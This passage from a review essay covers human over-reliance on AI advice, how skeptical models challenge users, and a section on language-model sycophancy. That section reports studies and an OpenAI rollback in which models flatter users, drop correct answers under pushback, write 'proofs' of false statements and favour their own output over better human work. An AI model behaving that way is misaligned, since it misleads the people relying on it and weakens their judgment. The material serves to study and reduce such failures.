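Tsuchiya and Baba also tested what happens when more than one model disagrees with a person. They assigned 260 people to work with one, three or five AI advisers, each right about 70% of the time, and had each person make 50 predictions. The advisers were decision trees, and a language model put their reasons into words. People entered their own prediction, read the advisers' answers one after another and then made a final choice.

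Each cell below shows how often people switched when most advisers were right, followed by how often they switched when most were wrong.

| Task | One adviser | Three, all agreeing | Three, split two to one | Five, all agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% / 51% | 90% / 79% | 46% / 40% | 99% / 80% |
| Reoffending | 36% / 27% | 54% / 58% | 31% / 25% | 68% / 42% |
| Dating | 42% / 44% | 59% / 68% | 37% / 35% | 63% / 56% |

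Agreement among the advisers made people more likely to accept both true and false challenges. When one of three advisers dissented, people accepted both kinds slightly less often than they did from a single adviser. The figures for unanimous mistakes are rough because there were few cases and people varied widely in how they handled them.

Following a unanimous panel usually helped, because panels that agreed were more often right. Having three advisers instead of one raised average accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and median accuracy from 64% to 68% on the dating task. It made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and having five advisers was not clearly better than having one on any task. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not improve people's accuracy, and some people said disagreement confused them.

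Part of this switching is a sensible response to how many advisers agree, but some participants also described social pressure, and one felt they "had to go along" with a majority. Yet average ratings of how pushy the advisers seemed never exceeded 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, even where people switched most. In a further test with 88 people, giving the advisers faces, names and a chatty style had no clear effect on accuracy or on how often people followed them.

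The decision trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. The original skeptical learner pooled the votes of many such trees. If a loan program displayed those trees as separate advisers, it would put more pressure on the officer without giving her more information.

### Trust in words and trust in practice

People can distrust a model and still do what it recommends. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three things that studies often merge: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and letting it affect the decision. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether the answer affected the decision, but few measured suspicion or checking.

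Disagreement alone does not seem to make people rely on a model less. Jones and colleagues had the language model argue against each person's answer in two of the first four conversations and for it in the other two. Without being told the right answers, people were no less likely to accept its arguments as the conversations went on. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people who had read several advisers' recommendations chose an adviser 8.3% more often when it shared their values but not their decision than when it shared both. When they picked an adviser for new tasks, though, their preferences shifted toward advisers that recommended the decisions they favored.

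People rely less on a model if they find out that its challenges were false. In the experiment with confident, correct answers, Jones and colleagues compared a model that had been right in all four earlier conversations with one that had been wrong in all four. The table shows how often each model then persuaded people to accept a wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
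|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two models could be due to chance. With feedback, people became wary of the bad model but trusted the good one too much when it eventually argued for a wrong answer. A loan officer rarely finds out quickly whether a model's challenge was right, so her situation is closer to the no-feedback condition in the bottom row.

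People's stated opinions of a model change more easily than their behavior. In a version without feedback, participants rated how often each model was mistaken on a seven-point scale, giving 4.0 to the model that was always wrong and 3.0 to the one that was always right. Yet the two models persuaded them almost equally often in the last conversation, 89% and 90% of the time. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study of mostly nurses, participants also reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them.

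A model's admission of doubt can also change people's behaviour, depending on how specific it is. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier work in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. In the wildlife experiment described earlier, people did slightly better when they knew the model had deferred, provided they couldn't see its guess. By contrast, Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings work. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no clear difference to whether medical students followed its diagnoses, perhaps because it didn't indicate which answers to check.

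It is less clear whether people trust a model less on later questions after it admits doubt. The closest test is the personal finance experiment, in which withholding advice did not clearly make people less likely to accept the adviser's later advice. However, withholding an answer is different from giving one and saying it is doubtful.

### How to word a challenge

People are less likely to change their answers after a single message than after a conversation. In the experiment where people began with confident, correct answers, some saw only a message saying that the other option was correct. They changed 17% of their answers, compared with 42% after a conversation. The single message was safer here because the model was always wrong, but a message that was right might fail to persuade people just as often.

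Flattery was the most successful persuasive strategy that Jones and colleagues identified in the transcripts. A designer who judged challenges only by how often users accepted them could end up rewarding flattery.

Explanations can also persuade people without helping them judge whether the model is right. Spillner and colleagues gave some participants a written explanation of the model's prediction. Among those with no experience of AI, 77% switched when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among those with experience, 51% and 37% did. People spent nearly twice as long considering the model's answer when it contradicted them as when it agreed, so a disagreement is a better time to offer an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues found more consistent benefits from citing sources, which make an answer easier to check.

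Another approach lets people find the problem themselves. *BiasEye* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a screening tool for university applications that shows reviewers where their scores for similar applicants differ, without mentioning bias. In a test with 20 people, the tool reduced inconsistent scores and made reviewers more confident in their results, but it also took more mental effort. FRANK's fairness check could present a pair of loan applicants in the same way.

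None of these experiments compared the same challenge worded as a question, a suggestion and a flat correction. The phone app asked whether its predicted place was correct, but used no other wording. A loan program could easily test this by randomly varying the wording.

### Why people stop reading alerts

Alert fatigue builds up over many challenges. Suppose a clinician gets 20 alerts a day and 19 are false. If she closes them all unread, she is right 19 times and saves the effort of checking. She may never learn that the twentieth was correct, because the patient recovers at home or seeks care elsewhere. Each harmless dismissal makes the next one easier, and because she doesn't read the alerts, she can't notice if they improve.

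In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned the right answer after each conversation. In one group, the model was wrong in each of the first four conversations, and the share of people who accepted its objections fell from 56% in the first to 35% in the fourth. In the fifth, the model argued for the truth with some people and for a mistake with others. Judging from the published totals, people accepted about three-quarters of the false arguments but no more than half of the true ones. The group had only 36 people, so this difference is tentative, but it fits the concern that false alarms make people dismiss true ones.

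The share of false alarms only partly explains why clinicians dismiss alerts. In the German screening study, radiologists accepted nearly half of the safety net's alerts, although most were probably false. These alerts appeared in fewer than one in 100 examinations, and each concerned a possible cancer. Red alerts were far more common in the Kenyan clinics, where clinicians initially overrode roughly four in five, judging from the published rates.

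By the end of that study, after the coaching and the comparisons with colleagues, the override rate had fallen to a little under 60%.

Making alerts more accurate may not be enough to get clinicians to follow them. In the later Kenyan trial, officers seldom followed red alerts fully, even though physicians judged nearly all the advice sound. The scarcity effect in the bail experiment suggests that showing them less advice might help. A clinic could also tell each clinician whether the alerts she dismissed proved right, which would give her the kind of feedback people needed to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one.

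## Does a skeptical model reduce over-reliance or create it?

An officer who dismisses every alert unread relies on the model too little. Designers of skeptical learners worry more about users relying on the model too much. They expect the model's challenges to prevent this, but there is also a good argument that challenges encourage it.

### Two opposing arguments

Challenges may reduce over-reliance because the loan officer decides before she sees the model's label. She can't copy the label, and she keeps practicing the judgment she needs to assess it. When the model objects, she can weigh the objection against her own reasons, and it prompts her to recheck the file. An ordinary decision aid doesn't prompt this thinking, because she can agree with it in one click.

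The opposite argument is that she learns to rely on the program over several months. If it catches her slips, each slip does less harm, and she has less reason to read the last page of the bank statements. If its objections usually turn out to be right, giving in is sensible because it saves time and seldom causes problems. Eventually she enters a quick first answer and waits to see whether the program objects. She still answers before the model does, but she no longer puts much judgment into her answer. In skeptical learning, the model also trains on the careless answers it doesn't challenge.

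A small increase in carelessness would cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, challenges reduced the officer's wrong decisions from 100 per 1,000 to 67. At the same response rates, she would be back to 100 if she got about 158 wrong at first, which is a fall in her unaided accuracy from 90% to 84%.

### Making people stop and think

Designers have long tried to interrupt hasty agreement with cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people reason before they can proceed. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with a simulated AI. The 199 people in their analysis looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion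 and explanation at once. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice, which they could then revise.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who faced a forcing step and 49% for those who had no AI. Forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all the pictures, they made no clear difference (57% compared with 56%), which implies that they lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. Having people decide first, the forcing step closest to skeptical learning, did not clearly work better than having them wait or click.

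More recent experiments test what people should think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from a language model. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final feedback, one group chose a step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

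People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed clearly from each other, but neither differed clearly from the group with no prompt. This may be because asking what happens if a step fails takes the plan for granted, while asking about its assumptions puts the plan in doubt. In the beekeeper's case, a loan program could tell the officer that the model treats eight months without income as unemployment, and ask whether the beekeeper was in fact unemployed.

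A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It links the assumption prompts to less accurate feedback than no prompt. But it also puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order and reverses the effect of the planted errors. This would happen if the analysis had counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones, in which case it would support the assumption prompts. Without a correction or a repeat of the experiment, it remains unclear whether the assumption prompts work better than no prompt.

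The strongest result comes from a simpler requirement, that users give reasons for their decisions. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and a language model then suggested eight revisions. The researchers had designed four of the eight to be bad, including one that cited invented references. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a reason for each decision.

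When students had to give reasons, they accepted 41% of bad suggestions, down from 65%. They accepted 86% of good suggestions with reasons and 81% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of sound decisions therefore rose from 58% to about 72%. The reasons were often shallow, such as "worth adding", and some students rejected every bad suggestion with the same few words. Having to write something may have helped mainly by making it as much work to accept a suggestion carelessly as to accept it after thinking it through.

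If the officer must explain herself only when she rejects the model's challenge, she has an incentive to accept it because that takes less work. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that incentive.

### Evidence and questions instead of answers

A program can also withhold its answer. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed "evaluative AI", which shows the evidence for and against each option and lets the person decide. Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), built a version that measures how strongly each fact supports an option:

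weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the option is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose 30% of applicants who default have irregular incomes, compared with 10% of those who repay. Irregular income then has a weight of log 3 in favor of "will default". A positive weight supports the option, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the fact makes no difference.

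Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model they used was wrong on half of them. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence supporting it. A second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
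|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices also did slightly better on a score that rewards being confident when right and unsure when wrong. But hiding the recommendation leads to worse decisions when the model is reliable. If both kinds of error matter equally, these figures imply that showing the full evidence is better than showing a recommendation only when the model is wrong in more than about 24% of cases. The true threshold is probably higher, because someone who rejects a wrong price may pick another wrong one. Evidence can also mislead. For one house it pointed to the wrong price, and everyone in a follow-up group shown the full evidence chose that price.

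Reflection machines ask people questions about their decisions. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) classify questions that such a program could ask, for example about a doctor's assumptions or the relevance of a patient's age. They cite an experiment in which people judged the logic of an explanation better when it was phrased as a question. In another study they cite, showing doctors evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve their accuracy but made them more confident in their decisions. Mistakes become harder to correct when people grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

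In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a prototype that displays questions beside predictions of how well treatments for back pain would work. The specialists doubted that the questions would help them reflect, since they already considered most of the factors mentioned or thought them unimportant. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for inexperienced colleagues. The researchers haven't yet measured whether the questions improve decisions.

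The four experiments on individual decisions differ in what they demanded of people and in what the researchers measured.

| Study | Time | Effort | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, forcing steps | Not compared | No more mentally demanding, but felt more complex | No clear difference |
| Ghosh and colleagues, prompts about a plan | Not compared | No clear difference in overall load | Of 12 people interviewed, six preferred the assumption prompts and four the "what if" questions |
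| Tao and colleagues, written reasons | More than doubled | Not measured | Not measured |
| Le and colleagues, evidence on all options | No clear difference | Not measured | Not measured |

How much people like an AI is a poor guide to whether it reduces over-reliance. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the more people trusted the AI and wanted to use it, the worse they did when it was wrong.

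### Devil's advocates

Groups sometimes ask a member to play devil's advocate, arguing against the prevailing view so that they don't agree too quickly. The role is unpleasant, and people rarely argue well for something they don't believe. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model in the role. Groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each member first made a prediction alone, then saw a separate AI model's prediction and discussed the case with the group. The language model argued against the other AI in some groups and against the majority in others. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

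Groups relied on the AI more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against the AI throughout the discussion. Arguing against the majority made no clear difference. But the improvement came mainly on defendants like those in the AI's training data, where the AI was wrong less often. The researchers had left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of that data, and the AI was right about only 48% of them, compared with 66% of defendants overall.

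The skeptical model added little to most aspects of workload. The groups that argued with it throughout made the best decisions but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. An employer who chose between systems by staff ratings of teamwork would therefore reject the most useful one. Members' remarks in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) were also mixed. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing with the group, while another thought the exercise wasn't worth the energy if the outcome stayed the same.

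A language model can improve a discussion without knowing the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model with no access to the candidates' ratings summarized the chat, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly.

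All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without the model, and people reported no higher workload. The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same groups also got summaries and prompts. Groups with the model were also far more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong. Only unanimous groups could count as correct, so part of the gain may have come from settling differences rather than from better judgment.

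In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third reviewed their own work, a third followed written prompts about people who might object, and a third received objections from a deliberately blunt AI agent. All three groups had about 15 minutes for this stage. Design work has no single right answer, so Han and Martelaro counted the changes students made rather than judging whether their designs were correct.

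Students who faced the agent edited an average of 1.93 ideas, compared with 1.60 for those given written prompts and 0.53 for those who reviewed their work unaided. The agent and the prompts both made students reconsider more than unaided review did, with no clear difference between them. Students rated the agent 5.13 out of 7 for enjoyment, although one felt it had criticized everything. Nobody outside the study judged the designs, so the extra edits may not have improved the work.

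Several students also said they felt more confident because the agent had "tested" their ideas. Han and Martelaro see a danger in this, since objections from a language model can't replace those of the people who will use the website. A loan officer could make the same mistake by assuming her decision is sound when the program raises no objection, which may happen only because the model learned her errors.

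### Does a safety net make people careless?

All these experiments measured what people do with a suggestion. The argument about carelessness concerns what they do before it arrives, and here the evidence is much thinner. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) offers a mathematical model of people who work only as hard as it pays them to. In one version, they make a full effort while the AI is unreliable and then suddenly cut back once its reliability passes

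(β − γ) / β

Here γ is the cost of effort and β is the benefit of effort when the AI gives no help. Suppose careful reading costs the officer the equivalent of €10 per application and saves her €100 worth of trouble when nobody checks her work. She would read carefully only while the checker's reliability was below 90%. Improving the checker from 89% to 91% could therefore make the joint decisions worse.

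The model shows that carelessness can be a rational response, but not that people behave this way. A real officer may also care about her reputation or her applicants, and she doesn't know exactly how reliable the checker is.

Users may also lose skills gradually. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) distinguishes over-reliance on a single answer from dependence, in which people stop using their own judgment. It argues that getting slower at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and people who depend on them may lose the broader ability to judge whether an answer makes sense. The paper argues that this risk exists but does not measure it, and the argument applies less directly to an officer who still decides every case first.

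The best field evidence suggests that a skeptical model does not create over-reliance. In Kenya, clinicians' first drafts triggered fewer red alerts over time, which would be unlikely if they were leaving the work to the checker, although coaching and fuller notes may explain much of the fall. Each alert gave a reason and a suggested action, which a clinician could remember for the next patient. She would learn much less from a challenge that showed only another label.

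A skeptical learner already stores the officer's first answer, which gives a bank the data it would need to detect either effect. If she starts to enter answers faster and then accepts more corrections, she may be leaving the work to the program. The bank would need to compare her with officers who get no challenges, since a better model would also find more to correct.

### Planted errors and random checks

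Airports use threat image projection to keep security screeners alert when real threats are rare. The software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, then shows the screener a message that it was a test, whether she flagged the picture or missed it. She sees more targets than she would otherwise and gets immediate feedback, and her supervisors learn how often she spots the fakes. But if the fakes don't look like real threats, she may only get better at spotting fakes.

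BRIDGET's random checks return real applications to the officer, and nobody knows the right answers to those. If she agrees with the model, she may have checked its label carefully or approved it without looking. The bank could plant invented applications with known answers. For example, the stated income could contradict the payslips, and the attached label could fail to reflect this. While the officer is in command, the bank could instead challenge a correct decision on an invented application to see whether she gives in. No real person would lose a loan because of the test, since the applicants are invented.

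Recent AI studies have planted errors to measure attention rather than to maintain it. In the study by Tao and colleagues, students who gave no reasons accepted 65% of the bad suggestions even though the screen warned that AI content can contain mistakes. A general warning evidently doesn't keep people alert. But neither that study nor the one by Ghosh and colleagues compared people who expected planted errors with people who didn't, and each lasted a single session. Weber and Taneja's recommendation to plant test cases for reviewers of AI agents therefore rests more on good reasoning than on evidence.

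### Where the two arguments part

Both arguments can be right because they apply under different conditions. One condition is whether the person commits to an answer first. Someone who does can't just copy the model, but she may defend her answer too strongly. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who decided first were less likely to use advice that was more accurate than their own judgments. Committing first also helps only if the person thinks carefully about that first answer. Once the machine is making the decisions, the officer doesn't commit to an answer first unless the program hides its label at a call-back, which removes the main reason to expect less over-reliance.

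The effect also depends on whether the model supplies an answer. When there are only two labels, even "please look again" reveals that the model chose the other one. The model could hide its choice by also asking about some decisions it agrees with. In the earlier example, it made 105 challenges per 1,000 decisions. If it added 105 requests about decisions that matched its own, a request would mean disagreement only half the time, and the officer would have to return to the file to check her decision. At €50 each, the extra requests would cost €5,250, still well below the €33,000 that the challenges saved. She might also change a few correct decisions to wrong ones on the second look.

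The third condition is how often the model is wrong when people see its answer. In the meal experiment, the forcing steps gained about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right, so they help overall only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. The house-price experiment implies a similar threshold of 24%. If the loan model challenges every disagreement, it is wrong about only 8.5% of all the officer's applications, so making her stop and think about every label would lose more accuracy than it gained. But 43% of its challenges to her are false, as are 89% of those to her careful colleague, so extra thought helps far more when people see the model's answer only in a dispute.

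Over-reliance becomes a danger again if the model gets so good that nearly all its objections are right. Accepting them is then the best policy on average, and people who see the results will learn to do so, like the participants who followed a reliable model into a mistake. Having users write down their reasons looks like the most promising safeguard, because it reduced acceptance of bad suggestions without reducing acceptance of good ones. But it may not keep working after many challenges, since some students quickly settled on a stock phrase.

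## Do language-model assistants push back and admit doubt when they should?

A loan officer who checks her decisions with a chat assistant instead of the bank's own program gets no skepticality score. Suppose she attaches the bank's policy, writes that it requires five years of self-employment, and asks for a letter refusing an applicant who has three. The policy requires only two. The assistant could point out her mistake or simply write the letter.

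The language model behind the assistant generates its reply one short piece of text at a time, and its training determines how likely it is to correct the officer. The model keeps no record of how often the officer or the model itself has been right, and the bank has no threshold to raise if the assistant objects too often. iRAG and AI Consult add such controls around a language model. Developers of general assistants rely mostly on training and written rules, and they have to test an assistant to find out how often it objects.

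### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than answer accurately. One likely cause is training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. But people tend to prefer answers that match their own views, and they sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, so the second model learns those preferences too.

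In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update made ChatGPT overly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. It promised to change its training and to let more people test models before release.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families to find the stage of training at which sycophancy begins. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. That training includes imitating example conversations as well as learning from people's preferences, so learning from preferences may not be the only cause.

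### When giving way is a mistake

An assistant that never changed its answer would be useless, because a user's objection is evidence. Suppose the officer disputes 80% of the assistant's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, her objection should lower the chance that the answer is right as follows:

| Chance that the answer is right, before she objects | After she objects |
|---|---|
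| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 93% |

The assistant should therefore give up loosely held answers much more readily than firmly held ones. But Yao and colleagues found that most of the models with further training dropped both kinds equally often when the objection named an alternative answer.

A model may also agree with a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the model knows the claim is false, and includes only facts that a model judges correctly when asked directly. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instead asks each question with and without pressure from the user, and records whether the first answer was right and whether the model kept it. A hypothetical comparison of two models shows why this matters.

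| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without pressure | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Right answers dropped under pressure | 12 | 5 |
| Wrong answers dropped under pressure | 10 | 30 |
| Gives way, all questions | 22% | 35% |
| Gives way, questions it got right | 15% | 10% |

Model B appears more sycophantic if every change counts, but it is the firmer of the two when it knows the answer.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that a model that seems to defer to its user might accept any new claim in its prompt, whoever made it. One test is to have the user and an outside source support different wrong answers and see which one the model adopts. Another is to tell the model that the user won't see its reply. If it agrees with the user only when it expects the user to see the reply, it is probably seeking approval.

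### How often assistants give in

In SycEval, a 2025 test, Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. As *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) explains, the test separates changes to right answers from changes to wrong ones. About 44% of all cases were changes to a right answer and 15% to a wrong one, so most of what the test counts as sycophancy improved the answer. The researchers supplied the right answer whenever a model had been wrong, so the figures don't show whether the models recognised good arguments or just gave way.

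BrokenMath (Petrov and colleagues, 2025) made the user's mistake harder to notice by altering competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false. GPT-5, the best model tested, produced a "proof" anyway in 29% of cases. Its successors are much better at mathematics, but that alone doesn't ensure that a model will check a premise before using it.

Longer conversations appear to make the problem worse. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested only questions that a model still answered correctly after the researchers swapped the answer options, which rules out many lucky guesses. All three models gave in more often when the user expressed a wrong opinion over several rounds rather than once.

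*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when users wrote in the first person. The officer would therefore do better to ask "How many years of self-employment does the policy require?" than to write "I believe it requires five."

These tests use questions with known answers and rebuttals written by researchers, so their percentages don't measure how often assistants mislead people in everyday use. The tests also use different models, so 58% and 29% can't establish a trend.

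### What agreement does to users

Sycophancy can make people more confident in a wrong belief without giving them any false information. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of numbers. If the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "rising even numbers", an assistant can truthfully offer 8, 10, 12 as an example. That example fits both rules, so it makes the person more confident without bringing them closer to the right one.

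An ordinary language model hindered people's discovery of the true rule and inflated their confidence about as much as one the researchers had told to be sycophantic. People discovered the rule about five times as often when they instead saw examples drawn at random from those that fit it. The loan officer faces the same danger if she asks an assistant for reasons to refuse the beekeeper, because she could get only true reasons and still learn nothing about the case for granting the loan.

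An assistant's agreement also affects how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. Participants who talked to a sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

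They also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted that assistant more and were more willing to use it again. User ratings would therefore have favored the assistant that did more harm. The experiments with forcing steps and devil's advocates found a similar mismatch between what people like and what helps them. Developers who want an assistant to disagree when necessary can't rely on satisfaction scores to measure whether it does.

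### What developers ask for

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version describes the assistant as "not afraid to respectfully disagree with the user" (OpenAI, 2025). If a user states a view along with a question, the assistant may acknowledge that view but shouldn't change the facts in its answer to fit it.

The Model Spec also limits how far the assistant may go in disagreeing with users. The assistant should be firm about facts but restrained about personal choices, and it must never steer the user toward an agenda of its own. In one example, a user asks whether a change in feelings means a relationship is over. OpenAI counts a blunt "yes" as a violation because it makes the decision for the user, and prefers a reply that helps the user think about what changed.

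Users can override the default of truthfulness, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that this requirement keeps any change of stance visible. The officer gives such an instruction if she writes "Draft the letter as if the policy required five years", but the assistant should not start to agree just because she repeats "I still think it's five". Users rarely make the difference so clear, and a model trained to be accommodating may treat persistence as an instruction.

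Anthropic gives its Claude models similar guidance in the constitution it published in January 2026. The company asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude should point out when a plan looks mistaken and then respect the decision of the person it works for, unless the task is harmful enough to refuse.

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a proposal from the research institute Forethought, recommends that an assistant state its disagreement, give a reason and move on without lecturing. The assistant should disagree more readily when the stakes are high, but hold back if the user would find the comment preachy or irrelevant. If the user still wants help, the assistant should help, because the decision is the user's.

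All three documents therefore leave the final decision to the user, as skeptical learning does. None of them sets a threshold for how sure an assistant should be before it objects, and one would be hard to enforce in a system with no explicit confidence score. The documents also describe aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach conflicting behavior.

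### When objecting does harm

Making an assistant less sycophantic won't help users much if it makes bad corrections instead. A knowledgeable user, like the careful loan officer, is so rarely wrong that most corrections to her may be mistaken.

A model is more likely to correct a user wrongly about recent events, because its knowledge stops at a certain date unless it searches the web. For example, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A model trained before then could firmly tell a user who mentions this that the problem is still open, and if it resists pressure on principle, it would repeat the error through several rounds of objections. Before an assistant disputes a claim about something that may have changed, it should check for newer information.

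Objections can also be paternalistic. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant insists on discussing the ethics first, since the business is legal and the user already knows that tobacco is controversial. An objection is useful when it supplies a fact or consequence that the user may have missed. Repeating a moral view that the user has certainly heard wastes their time and makes them less likely to read the next objection, as happened with alert fatigue in the clinics.

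### Have models earned the right to object?

In at least one field, the best models now make fewer mistakes than the experts who check them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49.

The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked them with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

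Astra had not seen the experts' answers, so its disagreements with them were not deliberate corrections. As in skeptical learning, people checked their work because two independent answers differed. Checking was worthwhile because Astra was so accurate. GLM 5.3, an open model, got 29 of the 50 problems wrong, so an expert who rechecked her work after each disagreement with it would nearly always have found nothing to correct.

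Even strong models sometimes rejected or changed the problem they were given. Without web search, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 replaced one problem's specified starting data with data from a related published paper. A user who couldn't check the physics might have accepted either mistake. Every problem had a definite answer. Each agent attempted each problem only once per condition, so the scores are somewhat uncertain.

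Models do worse on research that requires judgment at every step. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of complete research projects, classifies GPT-6 Astra's failures. Some came from subtle mistakes in formulas, and others from a lack of expert intuition, as when agents overlooked an important source of error. Other apparent failures were grading errors, in which the model that graded the work marked correct work as wrong. An assistant that made this mistake while checking a physicist's work would be challenging the physicist wrongly.

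Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. No model reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, and an assistant with this bias would advise people to replace good work with worse work.

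Greater ability may not remove a model's bias toward its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones showed no less of this bias, and some showed more. Asking a model to check its own objection is therefore a weak safeguard.

When an assistant should object depends on the task. If the dispute is over a calculation, a quotation or a rule in an attached policy, the user can check it, and a wrong objection wastes only a minute. The assistant can reasonably object in these cases even if it is only moderately sure, provided it shows the line or step in dispute. It has much less reason to press for its own draft of a user's memo when the difference is a matter of taste.

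### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant that can object also needs to recognise when its own answer is doubtful. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI does not say how much better each is than the next.

Suppose they are worth 10, 8, 0, −4 and −20 points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected scores are

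confident answer = 10p − 20(1 − p)

hedged answer = 8p − 4(1 − p)

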